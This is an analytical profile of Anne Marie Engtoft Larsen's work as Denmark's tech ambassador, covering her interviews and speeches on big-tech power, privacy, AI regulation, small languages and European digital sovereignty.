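# Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen's interviews, talks and media profiles as Denmark's tech ambassador

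## What was the tech ambassador's job, and where did she speak about it?

Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, who later took the name Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, was Denmark's tech ambassador from 2020 to 2026. A tech ambassador is a diplomat accredited to the technology industry instead of to a country. Denmark created the first such post in 2017, and she was the second person to hold it, after Casper Klynge. The Danish foreign ministry calls this work techplomacy, while tech diplomacy is the general term for diplomacy about technology among states, companies and other bodies. She spoke about the job to newspapers, on the radio, at conferences and to the Danish parliament. Her recurring subjects were the power of the largest technology companies, artificial intelligence and Europe's place in both.

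### An embassy to companies

Anders Samuelsen, the foreign minister who created the post, originally justified it by pointing to American technology firms that were much richer than some countries with which Denmark has ordinary diplomatic relations, according to The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017). In SBS's *Denmark ambassador for Silicon Valley* (2017), Klynge similarly said that Silicon Valley's top firms have more influence in the world than many countries do. He also asked his fellow diplomats whether a country in southern Europe or Latin America had a bigger impact on daily life than the big technology platforms did, a question Verdict quoted four years later.

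Verdict compared Amazon's market value of $1.7 trillion with South Korea's GDP. This kind of comparison is loose because it sets the price of a company against one year of a country's output. But Samuelsen's argument depended only on decisions made in California greatly affecting Danish life and on ordinary embassies dealing with governments, not on companies being equal to states.

*The TechPlomacy Approach*, a later text from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, explains the reasons more fully. First, technology was driving some of the largest changes in society, from automation and jobs to social media and elections. Second, the companies behind it had as much economic and political power as states, and policy-makers struggled to keep up. Third, states had become rivals over technology, including AI and 5G networks. The text dates from Jeppe Kofod's time as foreign minister, which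 began in 2019, so the third reason may partly reflect hindsight.

From the start, the tech ambassador's office was supposed to bring in business for Denmark as well as press companies on tax and disinformation. Its mandate covered export and investment promotion alongside security, cyber and development policy, and an official at the business ministry told NPR (2017) that his foreign ministry colleagues were "heavily engaged in the business agenda". Samuelsen nevertheless insisted that the new ambassador would be neither a sales gimmick nor a way around diplomacy between states, NPR reported.

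The tech ambassador deals with both companies and states. She and her staff work with companies as an embassy works with a host government. They raise questions and complaints from Danish authorities, on subjects such as terrorist content or privacy, and try to influence what the companies do. They also conduct diplomacy with states about technology in the EU, NATO and the UN. *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that more than 30 countries attend a yearly retreat on cyber and technology policy. Denmark and Australia together lead the global network of cyber and tech ambassadors.

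In 2026, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador advertised for an adviser in Palo Alto, listing six duties. Four involve reading and reporting: analysing developments and writing diplomatic cables, monitoring platforms, cloud companies and AI, following American and European regulation, and assessing what all of this means for national security. The other two are helping with visits by ministers and building relationships with companies and officials. An adviser's duties differ from an ambassador's, but the list suggests that the office gathers information at least as much as it negotiates.

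The law also limits what Denmark's tech ambassador can negotiate. Jovan Kurbalija, a former diplomat who directs the DiploFoundation, a non-profit that studies digital diplomacy, told Euronews in 2024 that Denmark cannot bargain with companies over AI rules, because that is the EU's responsibility. He named only cybersecurity as a field in which member states can make their own laws. His foundation had counted 63 countries with some presence in Silicon Valley by 2023. Most run a technology department at a San Francisco consulate, while Japan concentrates on trade and Switzerland on scientific exchange. Denmark's mandate was political, which made the post stand out but gave the ambassador no power to set rules.

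Companies also don't have to receive a diplomat. Klynge left at the end of February 2020 for a job at Microsoft, and he indicated to the newspaper Politiken that he had found it difficult to have meaningful discussions with the companies, as Wenande (2020) recounted in *Denmark to get new tech ambassador*. The Danish Institute for International Studies concluded in *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, a policy brief written after the change of ambassador, that the companies had not wanted diplomatic relations at all and that the lack of access to their leaders had damaged Denmark's ambitions.

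### A second ambassador and a harder line

Engtoft Larsen inherited this problem in August 2020, when at 33 she became the youngest Dane ever to hold an ambassador's post. Kofod wanted "a tech version 2.0", with a more goal-oriented effort to make the tech giants good citizens of the global community.

She came from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meetings of business and political leaders, and had worked there in Geneva from 2017 to 2020. According to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Meet the Ambassador*, she led its work on global public goods and on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a term for the current wave of AI, automation and related technologies. Her task was to get technology companies, governments and civil society to work together on the obstacles that keep useful technologies from spreading responsibly. She had therefore spent three years persuading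 companies to take part in discussions, which Klynge had found hard, though companies have more to gain from attending Davos than from meeting a government that has complaints.

Kofod presented the new strategy in February 2021, for the years 2021 to 2023. It had three aims, which Digital Watch's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021) sets out in some detail:

- **Responsibility.** Companies should develop and use technology responsibly, in proportion to their size and impact.
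- **Democracy.** Citizens and parliaments should have more say over technology, and global digital rules should rest on democratic values and human rights.
- **Security.** Technology should support Denmark's safety, through closer work with allies, NATO among them, and better resilience to cyber threats and disinformation.

According to the launch text, which Ruengchinda reprinted in *Denmark launches new strategy for 'TechPlomacy'*, the central idea was that the rights, laws and principles people live by offline should also apply online. The ministry provided the ambassador with teams in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing and planned a council of outside advisers.

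The DIIS researchers saw this as a real change of tone. The buzzword "techplomacy" had become less prominent, and early optimism about innovation had given way to worry about companies that defied the law and their obligations to society. The researchers linked the shift to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data and to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

It is difficult to tell from the ministry's own account whether the harder line changed anything in the companies. *Democracy*, by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, lists seven results for 2021 to 2023 under the democracy aim, but none is a change in how a large platform behaves. They are things the office did or helped to start, such as policy proposals for an EU foreign policy on technology, talks with ten European companies about a European tech alliance, and a partnership with NGOs, companies and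 other countries to monitor digitally driven violence, including potential genocide.

### From Silicon Valley to Copenhagen, and out of the ministry

Engtoft Larsen worked from Silicon Valley for her first three years, and the ministry then based her in Copenhagen from 1 August 2023. The announcement of the move, *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, doesn't give the year. It must be 2023, because the announcement quotes Lars Løkke Rasmussen as foreign minister, an office he took up in December 2022, and mentions a forthcoming strategy that the ministry published in the spring of 2024.

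Løkke Rasmussen explained the move by saying that technology played an ever-growing role in foreign policy, particularly in the EU. From Copenhagen the ambassador could spend more time with EU partners in Brussels, with the Nordic countries, and in Asia and Africa. The team in California stayed, and in 2024 Engtoft Larsen was dividing her time between the two offices. She presented the move as a sign of success, saying the dialogue with the big American companies had reached "a level of maturity" at which her staff could handle the daily work. That may be true, but an ambassador leaving the place her post was created for could be expected to say so. The move also fits the growth of the other half of her job, diplomacy among states.

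She left the post in 2026. On 7 September the Danish trade outlet Computerworld reported, in *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er* (2026), that after six years as tech ambassador she had started three weeks earlier, around mid-August, as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum. The Danish company works on quantum computing with light and has roots in research at the Niels Bohr Institute. Her last day at the ministry is less certain. Ditte Bjerregaard, previously her deputy, appears as acting tech ambassador in IDSF's *Ditte Bjerregaard*, a speaker profile from a security conference, but the profile is undated, so it doesn't show when Engtoft Larsen left.

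Denmark's first two tech ambassadors both went on to work for technology companies, Klynge for one of the giants and Engtoft Larsen for a small firm with concerns about foreign giants. In Computerworld's *Dansk kvante-virksomhed* (3 September 2026), she was already calling for more Danish and European money for quantum technology and warning of foreign takeovers. She had argued for European technology on the state's behalf as ambassador, and now she also had a commercial interest in the argument.

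### Her audiences

The Danish press covered her first. *Articles*, a list of coverage from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, includes an October 2020 headline in the daily Berlingske about the country's youngest ambassador getting ready to arm-wrestle the tech giants. By December, when she had been in the job for about four months, the trade outlet IT Watch had run a headline saying she thought Silicon Valley had understood the message. She later gave longer interviews in English to Tech Policy Press, Tech Monitor and Euronews, and took part in a panel at Davos. The documentary Techplomacy covered the role in 2026.

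Her office listed three appearances just after the move to Copenhagen: BBC Radio 4's *The Battle for Liberal Democracy* on 20 August 2023; an event called "TDS 2023" on 7 September; and DisinfoCon, a conference in Berlin, on 11 September. At some point she also joined a round table on "the global struggle for technological hegemony" with Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, and Tyson Barker of the German Council on Foreign Relations. *Session VI*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), is an undated set of photographs of the round table.

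Other organisers announced her as a speaker, which is weaker evidence that she spoke, since speakers sometimes cancel. She was listed for Les Rencontres Économiques, a 2024 meeting of economists and business leaders in France, and for International Media Support's 2025 Copenhagen conference for journalists and media organisations. She was also listed for Singapore International Cyber Week, which cybersecurity officials attend, though SICW's *Ms Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard* gives no year, and for two trade events, Quantum.Tech in London and V2 Security in Copenhagen. CPH:DOX, Copenhagen's documentary film festival, listed her as a guest in March 2026, still as tech ambassador. The biographies on these programmes are nearly identical, because they are taken from the ministry, and contain nothing about her arguments.

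A much more informative source is the speech she gave on 8 February 2024 to open a technical briefing for the Danish parliament's committee on digitalisation and IT. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text as *Tech ambassadørens indledende bemærkninger til det tekniske møde med Folketingets Digitaliseringsudvalg* (2024). She began by saying that technology has always changed societies, and gave the printing press, the telegraph, the atomic bomb and the internet as examples. She saw three differences this time. The first was speed. Meta took almost two decades to reach its present global use and influence, whereas practically every country was forced to take a position on ChatGPT within barely a year of its launch. The second was scope, because larger computers, better algorithms and biotechnology now feed into one another. The third was who drives the breakthroughs.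 Fifty years ago it was often public money, as with Kennedy's moonshot and, later, Denmark's investment in wind energy. Today it is enormous companies under jurisdictions outside the EU, which also run much of Europe's critical digital infrastructure.

The comparison of speeds is a little unfair, since it measures Meta by its users and influence and ChatGPT by the attention of governments. Her point about who does the work is more important to the argument, because it explains why a foreign ministry would want an ambassador to companies in particular. It also led her to prioritize legislation over dialogue. She told the committee that the companies were ten steps ahead and had operated for nearly two decades with few or no limits. The EU had passed laws to correct this "enormous asymmetry", she said, but diplomatic dialogue was needed too. Dialogue with the companies had been the whole novelty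 of the post in 2017, but seven years later she described it as a supplement to legislation.

She then listed Denmark's achievements. She said it had led efforts to set up digital diplomacy in the EU, which had since opened an office in Silicon Valley. It had also prompted NATO to pay more attention to new technologies, which had helped bring a quantum programme of DIANA, the alliance's technology accelerator, to Denmark. Tech for Democracy, a Danish initiative launched in 2021, had gathered more than 200 partners from governments, industry and civil society and started more than ten public-private partnerships. She was reporting to the legislators who oversee her ministry, shortly before a new strategy came out, so she could be expected to choose favourable examples. Even so, most of them concerned governments and alliances. She reported some new partnerships with companies and more exchange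 of information about cyber threats and disinformation, but she named no company that had changed its conduct.

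## What did she say about the power of tech companies and about AI?

Engtoft Larsen gave her fullest recorded statement on AI and the power of tech companies in an interview with Courtney Radsch, then a research fellow at UCLA's law school. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy, published the transcript as *A Conversation with Denmark's Tech Ambassador* (Hendrix, 2023) on 23 April 2023. At the time, ChatGPT was less than five months old and the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence.

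### Why send a diplomat to a company?

She told Radsch that technology companies supply her news, work, entertainment and social contact from the moment she wakes up until she goes to bed. She also repeated Klynge's point that some of these companies have more influence than many countries. In about early 2021, she had already told Tech Monitor that "a pretty small group of companies" had become critical to financial markets, labour markets and the ability to prosper.

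These companies still lack the legitimacy of a state, because nobody can elect them or vote them out. People on the American West Coast also don't go to work every morning wondering what matters most to a Dane. She said that laws were coming but perfect regulation would not arrive tomorrow, and that until it did, diplomats should tell the companies directly what Denmark cared about.

That reason for the job should weaken as laws are passed, but her two other reasons will still apply. Denmark expects companies to do more for society than the law requires, and legislators need to understand an industry before they can write good rules for it. "We cannot regulate alone without interacting with industry," she told Tech Monitor. These purposes can conflict, because an ambassador who depends on companies for information has a reason to be lenient with them. Critics have also asked whether treating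 companies like states gives them a status they shouldn't have.

Her bargaining power came mostly from the prospect of legislation. She told Tech Monitor that the industry had begun to realise that governments would regulate it and that the remaining question was how. She also said that Silicon Valley had responded very positively and that she had met senior people across the major companies, meetings Klynge had struggled to get. The only evidence for this is her own account, given when she had been in the job for only a few months.

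She placed her job in the history of diplomacy in *Updating diplomacy*, an essay from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador. The essay is undated, but it treats the EU's two large platform laws as still under debate and mentions a transatlantic summit held in June 2021, so she probably wrote it in the second half of that year. She described three waves of modern diplomacy. From the Congress of Vienna in 1815, states sent diplomats to other states. After the Second World War, they also posted many diplomats to cities like New York and Geneva to deal with international organisations. In the third wave, now under way, governments deal with companies too.

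The third wave differs from the second in that states founded the United Nations, gave it its powers and vote in it, but have no vote at Google or Meta. This matters for her argument about legitimacy, because it means the three waves don't explain why a company would listen to a diplomat.

Her four lessons from the job come closer to an answer:

- Access to headquarters makes a difference, though it takes time to reach people at the right level.
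- A diplomat has to bring something to the table, and the industry is genuinely interested in understanding governments' concerns.
- Companies differ from one another as much as countries do, in their business models, cultures and maturity.
- The work is useful at home, because it makes other Danish ministries more aware of the security and geopolitical side of technology.

Some evidence supports the first lesson. Her office aimed to change major companies' conduct in at least five cases that Danish authorities had raised, and *KPI 3*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, names three successes. Google made Greenlandic and Faroese standard languages in its Play Store. The office put TikTok in immediate contact with Danish stakeholders who wanted to limit the spread of videos of a Danish football star's heart attack, which the platform's algorithm had been recommending to users. It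 also helped speed up Apple's approval of Denmark's coronavirus pass. Somebody without a contact at headquarters might have waited a long time for any of these results. But they probably cost the companies little, and none of them affects how a company makes its money.

### Privacy and the business model

Radsch pressed Engtoft Larsen on this point. Radsch said that Silicon Valley's companies had pioneered an economy of personal data, so their differences with Europe over privacy seemed to be about business models. She asked how much progress the ambassador was making with them.

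Engtoft Larsen thought companies were starting to recognise that people don't want them to know their politics, sexual preferences or inner secrets, and that a good video or shopping service doesn't need this information. She named Apple as a company that had chosen privacy and done well with customers. She asked developers to invest in AI that needs less personal information, and she wanted governments to help with digital identities that reveal only whether somebody is over 18. She conceded that some business models still depended on a great deal of personal data, and said she hoped to see much less of this.

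Apple is a poor test of her claim because it earns most of its money from devices and can sell privacy as a feature. A company that depends on targeted advertising may lose income when it collects less data, and she gave no example of one that had chosen to collect less. She did credit EU law, which is better evidence for legislation than for diplomacy. She said privacy had become more important partly thanks to the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, and that newer EU rules aimed to limit what platforms know about children.

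Radsch had also asked whether any technologies were fundamentally incompatible with human rights and democracy. Engtoft Larsen named none. She said most technologies can serve opposite purposes but aren't neutral, because people put values into them when they design, sell and regulate them. She said democratic governments and like-minded companies could therefore build systems that don't help suppress civilians or spread disinformation. She also defended end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and the recipient from reading a message, and described security and privacy as a continuum. She did not say what a government should do when the two conflict.

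Radsch then turned to generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content. Developers train these systems on vast amounts of material scraped from the web, and Radsch cited research by a company's own experts, who found that making such models more private makes them somewhat less accurate. She also recalled that Engtoft Larsen had talked about mind reading at an earlier event for human rights activists. In reply, Engtoft Larsen spoke about the speed of change and the need for caution. She did not address the trade-off or say how a model trained on scraped data could meet her wish for AI that knows less about people.

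### "Slow down a little bit"

She thought it was "a good time now to slow down a little bit" because AI was moving much faster than legislation could. Two months earlier, she said, it had been hard to foresee generative AI doing more than writing funny speeches or drawing funny pictures. Now universities, newspapers and lawyers were using it, and deepfakes were getting close to looking real. The EU needed 27 governments to agree, so it could not write the rules within weeks or months. She thought it should not do so anyway, because Europeans had designed the process to be slow so that citizens and civil society would have a say.

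She said those governments covered "more than 350 million citizens", about 100 million fewer than the European Commission's figure of 448.8 million for the EU's population at the start of 2023. Her figure is close to the 1960 population of today's member states, which was 354.5 million according to Euronews' *Where is the EU's population growing the most* (2026).

She wanted to slow down some uses of AI but didn't ask anyone to stop developing it. If a business could optimise the energy use of its warehouse with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, she thought that was "great". But she would hold back from using AI for welfare benefits and legal matters, because mistakes there affect individual citizens, until policy-makers had a clear view of what the systems could do.

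In a well-known open letter, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had just called for a six-month pause in the training of powerful AI systems and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Radsch brought up the letter, remarking that signatories such as Elon Musk had a vested interest in the technology, and asked how to balance urgent harms against careful regulation. Engtoft Larsen neither endorsed nor rejected the pause. She replied that technology "still, not yet at least, does not move by itself" and that people decide how it is used, including whether a patient talks to a doctor or to ChatGPT, and whether a chatbot answers when a parent contacts a daycare.

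Her concerns were privacy, disinformation, jobs and decisions by public authorities. Her answers did not mention the loss of human control over AI systems, which was the largest worry in the letter, and the closest she came to it was the remark "Not yet at least".

Her insistence that people decide was aimed at fatalism. She disliked the picture of AI as a train coming at 250 miles an hour, which people can only board or miss. Her claim is less convincing as a description of who actually decides. When a citizen calls the municipality about a benefit, the municipality, not the citizen, chooses whether a chatbot answers. Radsch had also just pointed out that companies were already building the technology into their services.

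Radsch also described an African American man whom police had arrested because a facial recognition system matched him to a video from a state he had never visited. He didn't know why they were arresting him. Engtoft Larsen said that the judicial system can't rely on AI decisions alone, and that each decision must be explained and reviewed by a human. She said some cases may need several rounds of approval, and in others nobody should use AI at all until there are proper safeguards. An explanation would clearly have helped the man in Radsch's story, but human review might not have, since the police presumably knew of the match before they acted on it. Reviewers also need the time and confidence to overrule the system if their review is to be a safeguard.

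She spoke about jobs mostly in terms of what she would like. She said technology should relieve people of work that wears out the body but shouldn't make jobs obsolete, because millions of young people in the global South are looking for formal work, and in Denmark a job is part of growing up. She would rather talk to a human being about her medical records or a legal problem. AI might replace people in some cases, but she didn't think this was necessary or desirable. She didn't say what would stop employers from doing it anyway. Denmark's digitisation minister was due in Silicon Valley about a month later to tell AI developers what Danish politicians expected of them.

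### What became of the AI Act

Her division between harmless and risky uses followed EU policy. The European Commission proposed a law graded by risk in 2021, two years before the interview, and the final law keeps that design. The European Commission's *AI Act* sets out four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The high-risk level includes some systems that decide who gets essential public services, which covers much of what worried her about welfare. Her warehouse example would normally fall in the lowest level, along with the large majority of AI systems, which pose little or no risk.

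A weakness of sorting AI by its use is that the same model can run in the warehouse and in the welfare office. She had noticed this too, saying the new models were "coming close to general purpose technology". The Council and the European Parliament responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

Radsch had doubted that there was time to regulate, given that governments hadn't yet worked out how to regulate social media. "Of course we can regulate this," Engtoft Larsen answered. The EU did pass a law, as she expected, though Radsch was right to worry about delay. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024. Its first bans applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). But the standards bodies twice missed their deadlines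 for the technical standards that companies are meant to follow, which was partly why the EU amended the law in 2026.

The National Law Review reported that the amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, education and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028 to comply. In late 2026, most of the AI Act applies, but the rules for the uses she most wanted to be careful with will not start until more than four and a half years after she asked for a little time.

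### Small languages

In the interview, Engtoft Larsen acknowledged that companies can make more money in English, Spanish or French than in Danish, and that there may be no strong business model for languages with few speakers. But she said a society's culture depends on its language, and she didn't want a future in which technology is in English while Danish is associated with an old, analogue world. Her job also covered Greenland and the Faroe Islands, which are part of the Kingdom of Denmark.

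She first gave Greenland's population as 30,000 or 40,000 and later as 35,000. All of these figures are too low. Statistics Greenland's *Population January 1st by time and gender, 1977-2024* (2022) lists 56,609 inhabitants for 1 January 2023. Her argument still holds, since a market of 57,000 people is hardly more attractive than one of 35,000.

She said that not every platform offered its app store in Greenlandic. The Nordic Labour Journal's *Small languages need big language's help to reach IT giants* reports that people who build Greenlandic language tools spent two years trying to get a spellchecker into Microsoft Office. When they wrote to the big IT companies, they got a standard reply or none. Her office's success with Google's Play Store looks more impressive in comparison.

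Content moderation worried her more because of its effect on elections. She said platforms employ many moderators who read English but very few for languages that hardly anyone on the US West Coast speaks. A moderator who doesn't know Danish can't reliably tell a threat from a joke in a Danish election campaign, and dozens of other countries have the same problem. She didn't say how many moderators work in Danish or any other language.

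Her first remedy was to supply what the market doesn't. Denmark publishes Danish data sets for training AI systems, since few other countries are likely to do it. She also hoped that generative AI could produce artificial data for languages in which little text exists. And she wanted more open-source software, which communities could run on data in their own languages, so that they would make technology as well as use it. This would mean treating more technology as digital public goods, which anyone can use and adapt. She admitted this might sound a bit utopian.

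Her optimism gained some support within a year. Ellekrog (2024), in *Can tech and AI help save endangered Arctic languages?*, reported that Google Translate did not offer Greenlandic at the time, but ChatGPT could already translate it into Danish well enough to surprise the editor-in-chief of Greenland's broadcaster. It did worse translating from Danish into Greenlandic. The broadcaster tried only two texts, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a general model may learn a small language that no company would have built a product for. For other Arctic languages, public bodies had to push for support. Ellekrog also described how Microsoft added Inuktitut, which about 40,000 people speak, to its translator in cooperation with the government of Nunavut in Canada, and how Apple developed a Sámi keyboard with the Saami Council and a Norwegian university.

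### Who should be paid?

Radsch asked who should own the data in training sets or be paid for it, and mentioned the particular difficulties of indigenous communities. Engtoft Larsen said that indigenous groups who provide their language to AI developers need to be compensated. She said Denmark was in a different position because public investment in digital infrastructure is a normal part of its welfare model.

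This is in tension with her enthusiasm for openness. Once a data set is free for anyone to use, the largest companies can use it too, and the community that made it has little left to sell. That is acceptable for Danish, and even intended, because the state wants the models to learn the language. But a small community that wants both good language tools and an income from its data may have to choose. She preferred to avoid the negotiation altogether, because a small group facing a large company is like David against Goliath.

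She cited journalism as evidence. European countries were introducing rules under which platforms pay news outlets for content, but she said the money so far covered "maybe one journalist per news outlet per year", which did not change the outlets' business model or do much for a free press.

Radsch's last question was whether platforms should decide which news outlets appear on them. "No, of course," Engtoft Larsen said. Meta had briefly cut off most Australian media during a dispute over payment, which she thought showed both the platforms' power and their dependence on news. She put some of the blame on the public, who would rather watch "stupid TikTok videos" than read a well-researched article. She advised platforms and publishers to stop seeing each other as rivals over money and to think about their shared interest in trustworthy information, with the tech ambassador providing a place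 to talk. But she had just explained why a publisher whose payment covers one salary has good reason to keep arguing about money.

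## What did she say Europe should do?

When Denmark launched its first tech diplomacy strategy in February 2021, the Danish news site Altinget reported that the government wanted to curb the tech giants' power. The headline, which appears in the Danish foreign ministry's *TechPlomacy in the news*, ended with the quotation "We must have the power back". Five years later, Engtoft Larsen told an audience in Davos that Europe had focused so much on rules that it had failed to invest in its own entrepreneurs. She still wanted to limit what American companies could do, but she now talked more about building European ones.

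Connect Europe's short video *#ThinkDigital Interview* gives an idea of her early priorities. It is undated but probably comes from before the autumn of 2023, because it uses the surname Larsen and event programmes were calling her Meldgaard by then. The telecoms association's two-sentence summary lists her main priorities as explaining EU legislation and building ties between the EU and the companies in Silicon Valley. It doesn't mention helping European companies grow, but a summary that short could easily leave that out.

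### The 2024 strategy

In the spring of 2024, after moving her office to Copenhagen, Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its second strategy, *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World*. In the introduction, the ministry acknowledged the EU's global role in legislating on technology but added that "it is not enough to be those who make the rules". It argued that European companies also had to be able to compete worldwide, or Europe would lose its ability to lead in setting global rules.

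The strategy includes a chart of the world's 30 largest tech companies by market value in February 2024. Twenty-two were American and three were European: the chip equipment maker ASML, the software company SAP, and the chip designer Arm. Together the three were worth about $790 billion, roughly a quarter of Microsoft's value.

To change this, the ministry wanted the EU to reduce costs and burdens for companies, expand the internal market and fund joint research. Denmark would help its companies export, attract foreign investment and bring leading European tech companies together to talk with governments. Much of this is ordinary trade promotion, and the strategy gives no budget for it, but it does report 300 million kroner for a programme from 2023 to 2026 that helps civil society in developing countries and crisis regions use technology in its work for democracy.

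Engtoft Larsen told Euronews that spring that the plan would focus on making Europe a "tech superpower" that could compete with the giant companies of the US and China. The written strategy was a smaller change than she described. Promoting Europe as a technological leader is one of its twelve priorities, and it repeats the old demands that companies protect privacy and children, counter disinformation and open up their algorithms. She also said she would keep up relations with the big American companies.

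She said the obstacle was that "Europe is seen as 27 different markets and 27 different jurisdictions". A Danish start-up that expands into Germany and then France faces new rules and authorities each time, while an American competitor can grow large at home first. She thought Europe had to become more "pan-European" to keep start-ups from moving to the US.

### Richer and poorer countries

She also told Euronews that she had noticed "increasing tension" between the Global North and South. She said technology should help close the gap between them and be used "not to hold anyone down, but to lift them up". She expected the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles that UN members were due to negotiate that September, to become the "north star" for tech diplomats.

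UN members adopted the compact in September 2024. It can guide diplomats, but it doesn't legally bind governments or companies. Denmark had wanted it to protect human rights and to keep companies and civil society involved in running the internet alongside governments. Denmark also wanted it to address the divide between people with and without access to new technology, and to direct AI towards work on education, health, poverty and climate change.

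This goal is hard to reconcile with the wish to make Europe a superpower. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark wanted global rules to reflect European values, and it saw partnerships with countries such as Brazil, India and Kenya partly as a chance to show Danish digital products in new regions. Those countries may benefit from the products, but they would still be buying somebody else's technology, which is the position she wanted Europe to escape. The strategy also offers short fellowships in Silicon Valley, which is more generous because it would share Denmark's contacts with partner countries. She had earlier hoped that communities would build their own tools from open-source software, which would do more to make them independent.

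### What she said in Davos

She made her most detailed remarks on digital sovereignty, a state's or region's ability to control the technology it depends on, in a panel on 21 January 2026. The panel was part of the first GovTech Day, an event about technology for government, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. Ukraine House hosted the day, which drew ministers and senior officials from Singapore, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates, and executives from Microsoft and IBM, according to East Europe Foundation's *First GovTech Day at the World Economic Forum 2026* (2026).

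Denmark was in a dispute with the US. President Trump had threatened tariffs on countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland, and Fortune (2026) reported on 17 January that a delegation from the US Congress was in Copenhagen trying to reassure the Danes. The tariffs on goods from Denmark and seven other European countries would have started at 10% in February and risen to 25% in June. Trump dropped them at about the time of the panel, as Business Today (2026) reported the next day.

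Engtoft Larsen argued against shutting American technology out of Europe. "You cannot protect a way to success," she said, as reported by Thian in *Lessons from Europe on strengthening sovereignty through GovTech innovation*. For Denmark, she said, sovereignty was "about innovating in open, competitive markets". She wanted to buy great European products, but not a worse product "just because it's European". Her remarks in Thian's account don't mention Greenland, although she did speak of a "sense of urgency that we're feeling right now".

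But a new product is often worse than an established one, and it improves partly because customers use it and pay for it. If European governments wait until European products are great, some may never become great. Her fellow panellist Achim Berg, of the German organisation GovTech Deutschland, wanted governments to involve local start-ups in their projects. He said that successful American companies get at least half of their orders from the government. That can't be true of Apple or Meta, which make their money from consumers and advertisers, but his general point that a state can be an important early customer is reasonable.

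She came close to this point when she said that digitalising the state "has to be a top-down priority right now". It would make states stronger, support their other work and help local markets grow. But it would help local markets only if local companies won some of the contracts. Her rule against worse products allows that if quality includes security, because a service that a foreign government can cut off is worse in at least one respect. She did not say how much a buyer should pay, or how many missing features it should accept, to avoid that risk.

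### From one market to bargaining power

Together, her remarks in 2024 and 2026 outline how Europe could become less dependent. A single digital market would give start-ups enough customers to grow. With those customers and funding for later growth, they could stay European. Their success would give Europe more power in disputes with other countries.

She said that fragmentation makes companies leave, but gave no example of one that had left for that reason. Digital Watch's *Is Europe's Tech Sovereignty Feasible?* (2026) reports that market fragmentation was also a primary concern on another Davos panel the next day. That panel included the chief executives of SAP and the AI company ElevenLabs, and the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen. But SAP grew large from a fragmented Europe, and 27 sets of national rules matter little to ASML, which sells to a small number of chipmakers around the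 world. A single market would probably most help companies that sell to consumers or small businesses.

Her second link is what happens when investors want their money back. Start-ups raise capital in rounds, and after the second or third large one, known as Series B and C, investors often look for an "exit", usually by selling the company or listing it on a stock exchange. She said the only buyers with a great deal of money were American, and "we need a better exit market for the European startups". This is a better diagnosis than complaining about takeovers, because if Europe blocked sales to Americans without providing other buyers, investors would have less reason to fund European start-ups.

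She offered no figures on takeovers, but her ministry's chart makes the claim plausible, since few European tech companies are big enough to buy expensive start-ups. The chart also shows how hard the problem is to fix, because Europe needs its start-ups to grow into the large companies that could buy other start-ups. Pension funds and stock markets could finance that growth, but she didn't say where the money should come from.

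She later faced this problem from inside a company, Sparrow Quantum. Computerworld ran its article on the company under a headline calling for state support, and noted that the US and Britain had set aside billions for quantum technology. State support is compatible with open markets, but calling for it goes further than her remarks at Davos, where she didn't say how much of the investment should be public.

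Her best evidence was her claim that Europe was a net exporter of AI talent. She also called the idea that Europe has no culture of innovation or science "BS". Thian, citing a recent report, adds that Europe has 30% more AI professionals per head than the US and nearly three times as many as China. This is a good reply to the claim that Europeans lack the ability. It doesn't show that fragmented markets or a shortage of buyers drive AI professionals away, because higher American salaries could have the same effect.

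On bargaining power, she called the single digital market Europe's lever and said an integrated economy provides "power and weaponisation". But the size of the market already gives Europe some of this power, whether or not it has large tech companies. In *Why Greenland Could Spur Europe's Digital Awakening*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Emily Benson points out that American companies could lose business in a bloc of 450 million people with a GDP of over $22 trillion. A stronger European tech industry would make the threat to buy elsewhere more believable, which is probably the best argument for her third link.

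### Buying American with more control

Meanwhile, Denmark kept buying from American companies. Engtoft Larsen said in Davos that over the past year the government had been talking to American vendors about how they could guarantee it more control and security, but she reported no results.

Such talks can achieve something. CSIS describes how Google will serve sensitive German military and government needs with a version of its cloud cut off from outside networks. Benson expects Europe to spread its services over several American providers and slowly add European ones, because a complete break would be painful and expensive. She also thinks Europe can choose where independence matters, since military services might need it but holiday bookings don't. This is close to Engtoft Larsen's position, though Benson gives more weight to the Greenland dispute as a reason for Europeans to distrust American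 suppliers.

But a vendor can't promise what its government will do. In June 2026, *Tech er magt*, an opinion column in Computerworld, described how the American government had used a single email to cut off customers outside the US from two of the world's most powerful AI models. The models returned on 1 July, according to the legal publication Lawfare. A system that runs on a customer's premises might keep working through such an order, at least for a while, but a contract for an online service offers little protection.

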